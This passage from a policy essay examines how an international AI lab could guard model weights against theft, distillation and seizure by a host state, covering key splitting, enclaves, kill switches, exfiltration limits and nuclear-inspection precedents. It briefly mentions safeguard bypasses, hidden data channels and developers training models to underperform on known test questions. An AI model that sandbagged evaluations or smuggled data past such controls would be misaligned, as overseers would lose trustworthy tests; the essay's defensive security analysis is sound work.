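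The sites' risks would not be fully independent either. If all nine ran the same software on the same chips, one undiscovered flaw could open them all. Uniformity would make it harder to keep a service running, since identical systems can all fail together, but it would lower the risk of theft. A thief needs only one success, and nine different systems would offer more flaws to find. If half of each site's 2% came from shared flaws, the yearly total would be 9.6% instead of 16.6%.

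Members that insist on national copies should at least use identical equipment and install security fixes at the same time. Otherwise a thief could learn of a flaw from the first member's fix and exploit it against a member that hasn't installed the fix yet. But identical equipment doesn't reduce risks that differ between sites, such as a bribed guard, a careless administrator or a badly built wall.

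The case for one site is stronger if members pool what they would have spent on securing nine. Suppose this lowers the central site's risk of theft to 0.5% a year. Adding eight national copies at 2% each would then raise the total risk to 15.3% a year, about thirty times as high.

However, a single copy is still at high risk if its site is poorly secured. A site at SL3 might plausibly face a 30% chance of theft each year from the top-priority operations of a leading state. At that rate, the yearly chance of theft would be 96% with nine sites, but even a single site would be more likely than not to lose the weights within two years. The treaty should therefore set a security level for the one site as well as limit the number of sites.

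### What a thief gets

A thief with the weights can use the model without anyone logging that use. RAND notes that the thief also needs chips and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand word pieces.

A thief who steals only a model's weights avoids any safeguards that run separately. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Claude Fable 5, which the public can use, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole only Fable 5's weights would therefore have the same model as Mythos 5, but would still have to retrain it to remove any refusals built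 into the weights.

Someone who steals a copy of the model can train it further, for instance on classified weapons data, without repeating the lab's expensive training run. They can also study the model's internals to find inputs that make it misbehave, then use those inputs against the original. If ministries in nine countries relied on the same model, one theft could expose all of them to such attacks.

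Stolen access to a model is much easier to deal with than stolen weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them query several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of finding out because the weights had not been stolen.

### Getting the model's abilities without a copy

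Distillation weakens the case for a single copy, because it needs only the model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. The companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Commercial resellers spread the traffic across many accounts and mixed it with ordinary requests to make it harder to detect. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

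Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with these companies and supports the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines. American security agencies have since made the same charge on a larger scale, though they have their own stake in the contest with China. MeriTalk reported that their advisory of 8 September accused six named Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or word pieces, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, according to CyberScoop. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that distillation was the only case in the company's September threat report to involve its strongest models, the Fable or Mythos class.

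A distilled model is still worse than a stolen one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the companies cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also argued that their models' abilities may not hold up over time as developers get better at detecting and blocking distillation. A distiller needs a decent model of its own and chips to train it on, and it has to send its requests to a lab that can watch for them. Anthropic caught MiniMax distilling before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

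In a joint lab, however, the members are entitled to send requests. Anthropic's August assessment defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the attacker's model on high-risk tasks. A member with fifty testers, each running ten sessions a day, would collect 10,000 transcripts in twenty working days. It would need no fraudulent accounts, and its traffic might look like diligent inspection.

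The lab can make the transcripts less useful for training other models. Anthropic gives users summaries of its models' reasoning and, on Fable 5, also paraphrases much of the text the model writes between steps of a task. Other models that the company trained on these protected transcripts gained clearly less in coding and cyber skills, though results in biology were mixed. Anthropic does not yet consider the protections highly robust. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which might have made distillation cheaper.

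This creates a problem for inspection, because members need a model's full written reasoning to tell whether it suspects it is being tested. The lab could let inspectors read the reasoning on on-site machines and export only their findings and a limited number of examples. Ordinary government users would get summaries. Inspectors could still investigate, but their governments could build up training data only slowly.

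Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers close off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as distillation. A joint lab that restricts its members' queries to block distillation should therefore expect more attempts to steal the weights from its building.

### How long a stolen copy is worth having

A stolen model loses its value once anyone can download an equally good one. Epoch AI estimates that this takes about three months on average. If the joint lab also finishes a new model every three months, a thief who succeeds on a random day gets an average lead of about six weeks over people who wait. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers thought much of what Claude Mythos could do might already be possible with smaller open models.

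A six-week lead over open models may not be worth risking a spy's career or a good exploit. But six weeks is an average, and open models could lag much further behind in the abilities that matter most, such as designing a pathogen. A thief who stays hidden in the lab's systems can also take each new model as it appears, and RAND notes that the most capable attackers usually go undetected for years.

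As a compromise, the treaty could let a member take home a copy of a retired model once open models match it on agreed tests of dangerous abilities. By then theft would matter little, and the member would still have a model to use if the host cut the connection. The lab would first have to check that it had not built its current model from the same weights, because if it had, a thief could learn a good deal about the current model from the old one.

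### One site as a target

Keeping everything in one place makes it harder to steal but easier to destroy. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy research institute IAPS, lists both sabotage and theft as immediate and serious risks to AI data centres. If each site has a 2% chance of being destroyed in a given year, a lab with one site has a 2% chance of losing everything that year, while a lab with nine independent sites would almost never lose them all together.

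The lab could solve this with two sites instead of nine. A second site secured to the same standard would cut the yearly chance of losing every copy to 0.04%, but raise the chance of theft from 2% to just under 4%. Alternatively, the lab could keep a standby site that holds only encrypted weights and receives the key if the main site fails. Until then, the standby site would add almost nothing to the risk of theft, though the members would have to pay for chips that mostly sit idle or do less sensitive work.

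The standby site would protect the members better if it were outside the host state, because the host could not then take sole control of the model just by seizing one building. How much better depends on who can release the key.

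## Where the model is kept and who can unlock it

A standby site abroad protects members only if the host does not hold the key, so the treaty has to say where the weights are and who can unlock them. Its drafters have to plan for both outside thieves and the host, since a measure against one may do nothing about the other. For example, foreign guards and a remote bunker may keep every spy out and still leave the host with unsupervised access to the model.

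A host could cut off the other members, take over the site and run the model for itself, or it could secretly copy the weights.

### What a host can do to its partners

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it can cut off its allies. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says Anthropic suspended both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Winter-Levy (2026) notes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI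 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The US government first let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

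Those foreign governments were customers, whereas members of a joint lab would be owners with treaty rights. But a similar order would do more damage to a joint lab, because it would also bar most of its staff from their own work.

A host could also take control through its own law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the American government might use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept defence contracts and to control the supply of computing. Legal experts dispute how far it could go without Congress or the courts. The report is about a purely American project, but the same law might apply to a joint lab that hired an American company to build its model, as Forethought proposes.

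The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for shutting partners out. Britain and Canada contributed research and some scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Roosevelt and Churchill had signed a secret agreement on cooperation in 1943, but most members of Congress did not know about it when Congress ended the sharing by law in 1946. A published and ratified treaty would be harder to ignore, though it would not physically stop anyone from breaking it.

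### One site, at home or on neutral ground

Belfield proposes a frontier AI project led by the United States, with its allies and private companies as partners. He compares it with a national project and a private one on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and safety, and last on feasibility. He ranks it second on security, behind the national project, which can vet its staff more strictly. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, but they match what most advocates of joint labs concede.

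To narrow the security gap, Belfield would put the computers in the United States and have the American security services run physical, cyber and personnel security. He rejects spreading them over several countries because that would cost more, weaken security and make monitoring harder. He cites an experiment in which a small model took about twice as long to train when the computers were spread out this way.

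Of the four arrangements, this one probably protects the model best against foreign spies but worst against the host government. The guards, network administrators and vetting officers would all answer to the host. Belfield expects the host to make the decisions too, after consulting its allies, who could object or leave but could not take the model with them.

Hausenloy and colleagues want their single facility, MAGIC, in a neutral country, with specialised hardware and no internet connection. They suggest Singapore for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. A small state has less use for a stolen frontier model than a great power does, and more to lose from angering its partners. But it may find it harder to resist a great power that wants the weights.

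The treaty could make the site inviolable, as Switzerland's 1955 agreement with CERN made CERN's premises, so the host's police could not enter without the lab's consent. The site would still need the host's electricity. Belfield estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 100 megawatts and a million draw about a gigawatt, which is a lot for a small country. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, partly because of their power use.

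A neutral host that did not join the lab would also break a rule in the plan by Abecassis and colleagues, who want as little computing as possible in non-member states because they worry that foreign providers might tamper with the model or cut off access to the computers. A small member state would be a better host. MAGIC's fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, though the proposal acknowledges that this would make security and control harder.

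### National copies with licensed operators

Belfield also considers two ways to give members the finished model. In the first, users in every member state send requests to the central project. In the second, the project securely transfers the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which adapts the model to local needs and sells access to it. Users would get faster responses from a local copy than from the central project.

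He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Someone would have to monitor the licensees, as inspectors monitor nuclear fuel, to stop them from copying the model or training it to do dangerous things.

The comparison with nuclear fuel makes national copies look safer than they are. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but a licensee that copies a model's weights still has the original to show them. Power stations also get low-enriched fuel, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. The AI equivalent would be a smaller or older model, and a licensee with the full model would have something closer to weapons-grade material.

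Licensed copies protect members well from a cut-off, but they give thieves nine sites to attack. They also don't restrain the host, because it would be running its own copy.

Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide whether to license the models, run them centrally with access for all, publish them or combine these options. Their plan assumes licences for illustration and calls for a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members. A proposal can reasonably leave this open, but a treaty that promised each member "a licence" would have to specify whether that meant receiving the weights or only the right to send requests.

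### How a threshold key works

Forethought proposes to encrypt the weights "if technically feasible" and distribute the parts among nine founding members, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

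The lab would first encrypt the weights with a random key, typically 32 bytes long. The one-terabyte file is useless without the key, so the lab could store it in several countries. The lab would then split the key into shares, each small enough to fit on a smart card. It would split the key instead of the file because each share of the file would be as large as the whole file.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two holders should be able to recover it. The lab draws a random line that starts at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one point on it. The first holder gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it starts at 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could start at any number.

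To let any six of nine holders recover the key, the lab uses a polynomial of degree five, a curve that six points determine, and gives each holder one point as a share. Five holders who pool their shares still learn nothing about the key. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes that guarantee exact.

To unlock the weights, six members send their shares to an approved machine, which rebuilds the key. More advanced schemes let each member's device do part of the decryption, so the whole key never exists in one place. The members' devices can also create the shares together, since otherwise whoever generated the key could keep a copy.

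If each share has a 10% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that thieves get at least six of the nine is about 0.006%. If each holder is available 95% of the time, at least six are available about 99.94% of the time.

| Shares needed | Chance that thieves get enough | Chance that enough holders are available | Members who can block decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
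| 1 of 9 | 61% | Almost 100% | All nine together |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 99.997% | Any five |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 99.94% | Any four |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 99.2% | Any three |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 63% | Any one |

Six of nine is a sensible compromise, because unanimity would let a single member, or a single broken device, lock everyone out.

But the 0.006% depends on two conditions. One is that the shares don't all have the same weakness. If all nine members used the same device, and there were a 1% yearly chance of someone finding a flaw in it, that flaw alone would pose about 150 times the risk of separate thefts from the nine members. Key holders should therefore use different equipment, since a thief needs six shares. Identical equipment is better for members with national copies, because a thief needs only one copy.

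The other condition is that stolen shares don't accumulate. Over five years, the chance that any given share has been stolen rises to 41%, and the chance that thieves have six rises to 11%. The members can prevent this accumulation by replacing their shares every year without changing the key. Old shares don't work with new ones, so a thief has to start again after each replacement, and the five-year risk of thieves having six falls to about 0.03%.

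The keys would also shift power from the United States to the other founders. In Forethought's plan, the United States has 52% of the equity and the other eight founders share 15%, but those eight would hold eight of the nine key shares. Six of them could unlock the model without the United States, though they could never win a major vote without it. The US government would probably notice this. The lab could encrypt the weights a second time with a key only the host held, but then the host could lock everyone else out, which the shares are meant to prevent.

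The nine shares are not politically independent either. The founding members Forethought proposes are the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Five Eyes would need only one more member to unlock the model, so the other four could stop them only by all refusing. Belfield notes that America's East Asian allies rely on it for their defence, so Japan or South Korea might find it hard to refuse.

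### The weights have to be unlocked to run

A split key protects the weights only in storage. If the model runs around the clock, usable weights are always in the chips' memory, in a building the host controls. They are also there throughout training, before there is a finished file to encrypt, so a host that copied them then would never need a key.

Secure enclaves are the most practical answer. Before receiving any key shares, the enclave sends the members signed evidence of which software it is running. If it is the version they approved, their devices send the shares in a form that only that enclave can read. The enclave then rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights inside the protected part of the machine. The host's administrators can restart the server or switch it off, but they should not be able to read the weights.

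Enclaves slow models only slightly, usually by a few per cent for large language models on Nvidia's H100. The inconvenience to engineers is a bigger drawback, because they can't easily look inside an enclave when something breaks, and members have to approve each software update.

The bigger problem with enclaves is trust. They protect better against an administrator with a stolen password than against an owner who can tamper with the hardware. In 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The chipmakers don't promise that enclaves will withstand such physical attacks. A host that had seized the building would have the machines, a national laboratory and plenty of time. Members must also trust the manufacturer, which builds a secret identity into each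 chip. If the host is the United States and the chips come from Nvidia, the manufacturer is under the host's jurisdiction. Abecassis and colleagues say they may reconsider their distrust of foreign computing if better hardware security makes physical access much harder to exploit.

Joint computation would avoid putting the whole model in one place. Each member's machine would hold a random-looking share of every weight, and the machines would compute an answer together without any of them having access to the actual weights. They can add numbers separately but have to exchange messages to multiply them, and running a language model is mostly multiplication and addition.

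The delay makes this impractical across continents. A signal takes at least a tenth of a second to travel from London to Tokyo and back through optical fibre. If a model has 100 layers and each needs ten exchanges, one word piece takes 100 seconds and an answer of 500 word pieces takes about 14 hours. Even with its machines close together, PUMA, a research system from 2023, needed about five minutes per word piece for a model with seven billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the illustrative joint model. Faster methods have appeared since. Putting all the machines in one building would also save time, but it would let the host seize all of them together.

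A cruder option is to keep the first half of the model's layers in one country and the second half in another. Each word piece then needs one round trip between the two sites, so even between London and Tokyo a user could get up to ten word pieces a second. A host that seized its own site would get only half the model, but it could train a replacement for the missing half and would start well ahead of anyone who had nothing. This would suit a lab whose computers were already divided between countries, as in Forethought's plan, which places half of them in the United States and half with other founders. Thieves would have two sites to attack, but they would have to breach both to get the whole model.

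Members could control the chips as well as the weights. Belfield describes a scheme in which chips start a training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. That could stop a host from secretly retraining the model for its intelligence service, if the chips also enforced the rule on small jobs. But the scheme gives each member a veto, and Belfield expects the hardware to take time to develop.

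### Kill switches

To guard against an American seizure, Forethought's plan also gives every founding member's leaders access to kill switches. The newsletter version concedes that Washington might not accept this. It suggests that each founder could instead own a share of the chips and destroy that share if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

The milder version would leave the host with the model. If the joint lab's 100,000 chips were divided in the same proportions as Forethought's equity, the United States would own 52,000 of them, and sixteen are enough to run the illustrative model for a small group of users. Destroying the other 48,000 would not reverse the seizure, but it would make it less profitable, since the host could serve fewer users and would train new models more slowly.

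A kill switch for the whole site would do more, but a remote signal has to travel over cables on the host's territory, and the host could cut them first. It would be safer to make the machines stop unless members keep renewing their permission. Six of the nine might approve one week of operation at a time, and the enclaves would erase the decrypted weights if approval lapsed. A host that cut the cables could then run the model for at most a week, unless it broke into the enclaves. Neither measure would help if the host already had a copy outside them.

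The members also have to consider mistaken shutdowns. If any one of nine leaders can stop the lab, and each has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown is 8.6% a year. If three have to act together and their mistakes are independent, the chance is about 0.008%. A switch that only erases decrypted weights does little lasting harm, because the members can unlock the stored file again. A switch that destroyed all 100,000 chips would cost the members $3 billion, at around $30,000 a chip. The treaty could let any three members pause the lab and require six to destroy anything.

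### The locks on American weapons in NATO

The United States faced a similar problem when it stationed nuclear weapons with its European allies in the 1950s. The allies owned the territory and many of the aircraft and missiles that would carry the weapons, but American law required the weapons to stay in American custody. In practice, that custody could be minimal. In 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress. They saw allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and a lone young American soldier guarding them with a rifle.

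Engineers at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, had been working on a lock that kept a weapon from arming without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, known as permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons in NATO, including those assigned to American units. An ally could then have a bomb under its own aircraft but be unable to use it without the code. The Thor missiles that Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963 had a simpler system, which needed one key from a British officer and another from an American.

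The locks became more important in 1974, when two allies, Greece and Turkey, came close to war over Cyprus while both hosted American nuclear weapons. If either government had seized a weapon, the locks would have given Washington more time to recover it, though Washington also relied on the American troops guarding the weapons.

A joint lab would have much the same problem, because its members would be leaving valuable property on another state's territory. NATO's experience suggests that states will accept this if a lock prevents the host from using what it holds, but that they will also want their own people stationed next to the lock.

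A nuclear weapon can deter without ever being unlocked, but a model is useful only while it is unlocked. A government that broke the lock on one bomb would have one bomb, while a host that extracts a model's weights once can make as many copies as it likes. Washington also held all the codes to its own weapons, so it never needed the agreement of five other governments to use them. The arrangement protected Washington from the host governments but gave them no protection in return. In an American-led joint lab, the United States would be both the largest owner and the host.

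### Matching the arrangement to the fear

The custody options protect members from different things.

| Arrangement | Theft by outsiders | Host cuts members off | Host keeps the model for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site run by the host | Strong protection, if the site is well built | None | None |
| One site on neutral ground | Strong, if the small state can guard it | Fair, because the host gains less | Fair, for the same reason |
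| Licensed national copies | Weak | Strong | None |
| One running site, a split key and an encrypted standby copy abroad | Strong for stored weights, but the running site still needs guarding | Strong, if six members agree | Limited to what the enclaves can withstand |

Members that mainly fear theft by outsiders should choose one site and let their most capable security service guard it. This makes sense for countries that already share their most sensitive intelligence, or for a group in which no member could do much with the model alone. The seven European countries behind EFAI are closer to the second case than an American-led project would be.

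Members that mainly fear being cut off should insist on the split key and the standby site. In a crisis like that of June 2026, six of them could unlock the stored weights abroad and restart the model without the host's permission. The members would have to rehearse the move, because an unpractised key ceremony may well fail. This gives them most of what a national copy offers, without creating eight more sites for thieves to attack.

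No custody rule reliably stops a host that is willing to seize the building and take the machines apart. Members have to deter such a host by making seizure against its interests. Winter-Levy argues that middle powers gain in almost every scenario from controlling something the frontier AI industry needs. The Netherlands, for example, makes the lithography machines that leading chipmakers depend on. If members withheld such supplies, a host that seized this year's model might find it much harder to build next year's. This threat would lose its force if the seized model were good enough to help the host replace its suppliers, so a treaty that relies on the threat should require members to review their custody rules before each major training run.

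## How members can examine the model without taking a copy

A member without its own copy has to test the model on machines in the host state. The lab worries that inspectors will take a copy of the weights, and the member worries that the host will read its test questions.

Suppose a member wants to know whether the lab's newest model could help someone make a particular chemical weapon. The member's chemists have written 400 test questions, many of them classified.

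### From request to report

The member first submits a written request stating which question on the treaty's list it wants to answer, which version of the model it wants to test, how much access it needs and what results it wants to take away. Here it asks for black-box access with the safeguards off, and for three scores, one for each stage of making the weapon. The lab learns that the member is worried about chemical weapons, but not which weapon. Because the member has declared these results in advance, the lab can block any other output from the test.

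The member writes the test code on a mock model because it can't yet use the real one. The mock model accepts the same inputs but contains nothing worth stealing. The test code passes each question to the model, collects the answers and calculates the scores, and the member can keep it separate from the questions. The lab's security staff then review the code line by line, looking for commands that open a network connection, copy weights from memory or write more than the three scores.

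Tests can be run at the lab, where the weights are stored. One option is a guarded inspection room whose terminals connect to the model's machines but not to the internet. Inspectors leave their phones and drives outside. They can read the model's full answers and written reasoning on screen, and follow up anything odd straight away. An engineer could still remember a training method after reading a page about it, though nobody could memorise a trillion weights.

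The member also has to trust the room, because the host could hide a camera in it or interfere with the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, accepted a similar risk at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, where its inspectors share a laboratory with the operator. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) criticises this arrangement for making tampering easier. Members should bring their own terminals and leave them under seal between visits.

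A remote test interface is cheaper. Testers in the member's capital send prompts over a network the lab controls, and the lab limits how many they can send. The interface suits frequent, routine tests with the model's safeguards on, but the lab can read every prompt.

For classified questions, the member would do better to use a secure enclave at the lab, which can hide the questions from the lab and the weights from the member.

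The lab has to check the scores for leaks before releasing them, because dishonest code could hide other information in their digits. Three whole-number percentages can carry about 20 bits, enough for two of the model's one-byte weights. Separate scores for each of the 400 questions, to six decimal places, could carry about a kilobyte. The full answers, at 500 word pieces each, would come to about 800 kilobytes. The lab can enforce the agreed format automatically without seeing the scores, but somebody has to read any free text.

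Finally, the enclave sends out the three scores over a one-way link, with a record of the model version and the code that produced them. It erases the questions and answers. The lab keeps the approved code so that the member can repeat the test on the next model without another full review.

### What an enclave hides, and from whom

An enclave's processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key and destroys the key when the enclave stops. As when members unlock the weights, both parties check which software is running before they send anything.

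Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain the principle in *Double Blind Evals* with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports who is richer and deletes everything else. Each checks that the enclave is running that program before sending in a balance.

An AI test is harder because the program itself may be secret. The lab's code for running the model reveals its architecture, and the member's grading code may reveal what its chemists know. The researchers propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave. Software checks that the hidden code meets this condition. The test runs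 only after both sides approve it, and the results go only to the recipients they agreed on.

Keeping the test questions secret also keeps the test useful. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. Questions can also leak into training by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models.

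But an enclave that hides a member's questions can also hide misuse. The member could include real weapons problems in its 400 questions and read the answers at home, with the model's safeguards off. It could also train its own model on the answers. The lab should therefore require grading inside the enclave, where a program compares the answers with the chemists' answer key and releases only the scores. If a person has to judge the answers, that person can read them in the inspection room.

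### What the pilots have shown

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software called PySyft, has tried this approach on progressively more sensitive material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI, then called the UK AI Safety Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret test.

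The pilot ran in an enclave on one Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve the test and get the result, even though they were all on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to moving the files, running the test and returning the result. The participants did not try to hide the model's architecture.

OpenMined and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, applied the same software to training data. According to EleutherAI, an outside evaluator practised on mock data, then searched a model's private training data for harmful material. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the project as a demonstration of the method rather than a search for a particular result. Members of a joint lab could use this method to check training records without taking copies.

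In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a commercial model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

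Trask and colleagues report that the tests ran successfully, but they don't give the model's size, its scores or the cost. The whole model fit on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can have at most about 80 billion parameters at one byte each. The illustrative joint model is more than twelve times that size, so it would need an enclave spread over many chips. Such enclaves are still future work, and the timing of messages between the chips could reveal something about the model.

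Computing probably cost little, since an H100 rents for a few dollars an hour. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) likewise calls for simpler bureaucratic procedures and better infrastructure. NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations to inform voluntary standards, which might reduce the paperwork.

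The Google pilot also involved shortcuts that a wary member should not accept. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and rewriting it from open components would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could check all of it. AVERI knew this and agreed to go ahead. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source to confirm that it matched. Google's own services signed and verified the evidence of what was running, and Google also supplied the model and the cloud.

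That may be enough to stop prompts from leaking into training by accident, but it would not reassure a member that suspected the host. Trask and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the cloud provider and the chipmaker won't work together against the user, and an American host might be able to get them to do so. A member with very sensitive questions might still have to ask less revealing ones.

### How much can leave

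A lab can limit how fast data leave the building. Weights that fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, would take about 93 days to leave at one megabit per second and about 25 years at ten kilobits per second. The limit has to apply to the whole site rather than to each member, because nine members with one megabit per second each could together remove the weights in about ten days. A thief could also compress the weights to half a byte each, which would halve the time but lose some quality.

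Such limits do little to protect anything smaller than the weights. The table assumes transcripts of 2,000 word pieces and a 20-page description of how the lab trained the model.

| What leaves | At one megabit per second | At ten kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (one terabyte) | 93 days | 25 years |
| 10,000 transcripts (80 megabytes) | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| The training method (60 kilobytes) | Half a second | 48 seconds |
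| A decryption key (32 bytes) | Under a thousandth of a second | A fortieth of a second |

Anthropic counts extracting about ten thousand transcripts as a successful distillation attack, and a member could extract that many overnight at the slower rate. The lab should therefore also limit the total amount of data a member can take out per inspection. With a limit of 100 kilobytes, a member would need 800 inspections to collect the transcripts, but the training method would fit into one.

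Only a check of the contents of an inspector's report can stop the inspector from using it to leak secrets. A reviewer would notice a description of the training method, but not a well-hidden key. A 32-byte key has 256 bits, and a dishonest inspector could encode them by choosing between two synonyms at 256 places in a long report. So the lab should keep its keys on machines that no inspector can reach.

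Some of the inspectors' findings are small but worth stealing. A sentence that gets past the model's safeguards might take up 100 bytes, and it would work against every ministry that uses the model. Inspectors could report that a bypass exists and how serious it is, but leave the exact wording at the lab until its staff have fixed the problem.

### How inspectors got into the centrifuge halls

The best precedent for this kind of inspection comes from uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. A commercial plant raises that to about 4% for reactor fuel by passing uranium gas through groups of linked centrifuges called cascades. If the operator rearranged the pipes between the cascades, the same machines could produce highly enriched uranium for bombs. Inspectors could weigh and sample the cylinders that went in and out, but they had to enter the centrifuge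 hall to rule out hidden production. The operators feared that inspectors would learn how the centrifuges worked and pass the design to competitors or to states that wanted a bomb.

In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. From outside, they could not assure anyone that the plant was enriching uranium no further than it had declared. Walker (2017) found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disputes over such issues had delayed a common approach by more than a decade.

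In November 1980 Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany, which all held the technology, set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with two inspectorates, the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. They started with a wide range of options. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) narrows 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures to ten strategies for a plant planned in Ohio, ranging from inspectors carrying their own instruments through the hall to detectors on the roof.

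In one strategy, inspectors would wait outside while plant staff took sealed instruments to agreed places and made the measurements. Gordon and colleagues considered this the hardest strategy to carry out, because inspectors would need proof that the staff had measured the right place. They rejected a version in which an employee carried a camera around the plant, because they could easily imagine the plant misrepresenting what the camera showed. A member that lets lab staff run its tests, without an inspector or an enclave, has the same problem.

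The project concluded on 4 February 1983. Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the participants chose "limited-frequency unannounced access", or occasional surprise visits to the cascade halls. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) describe these visits in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*. Inspectors typically make 4 to 14 a year and ask to enter within two hours of giving notice. They look for new equipment and altered pipes, measure radiation from the pipes and wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium. They compare the hall with reference photographs, which stay at the plant under the joint seal of the IAEA and the national authorities.

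The inspectors gave up a good deal. They don't examine the centrifuges' rotors or bearings, which are inside casings. Operators seldom let them take gas samples from the cascades and generally don't allow video cameras in the halls. Some countries don't permit surprise visits at night or at weekends. In return, the operators let inspectors walk through the most sensitive part of the plant and gave up control over when they arrive. Operators also have to label the pipes and leave them visible so that inspectors can trace them from end to end.

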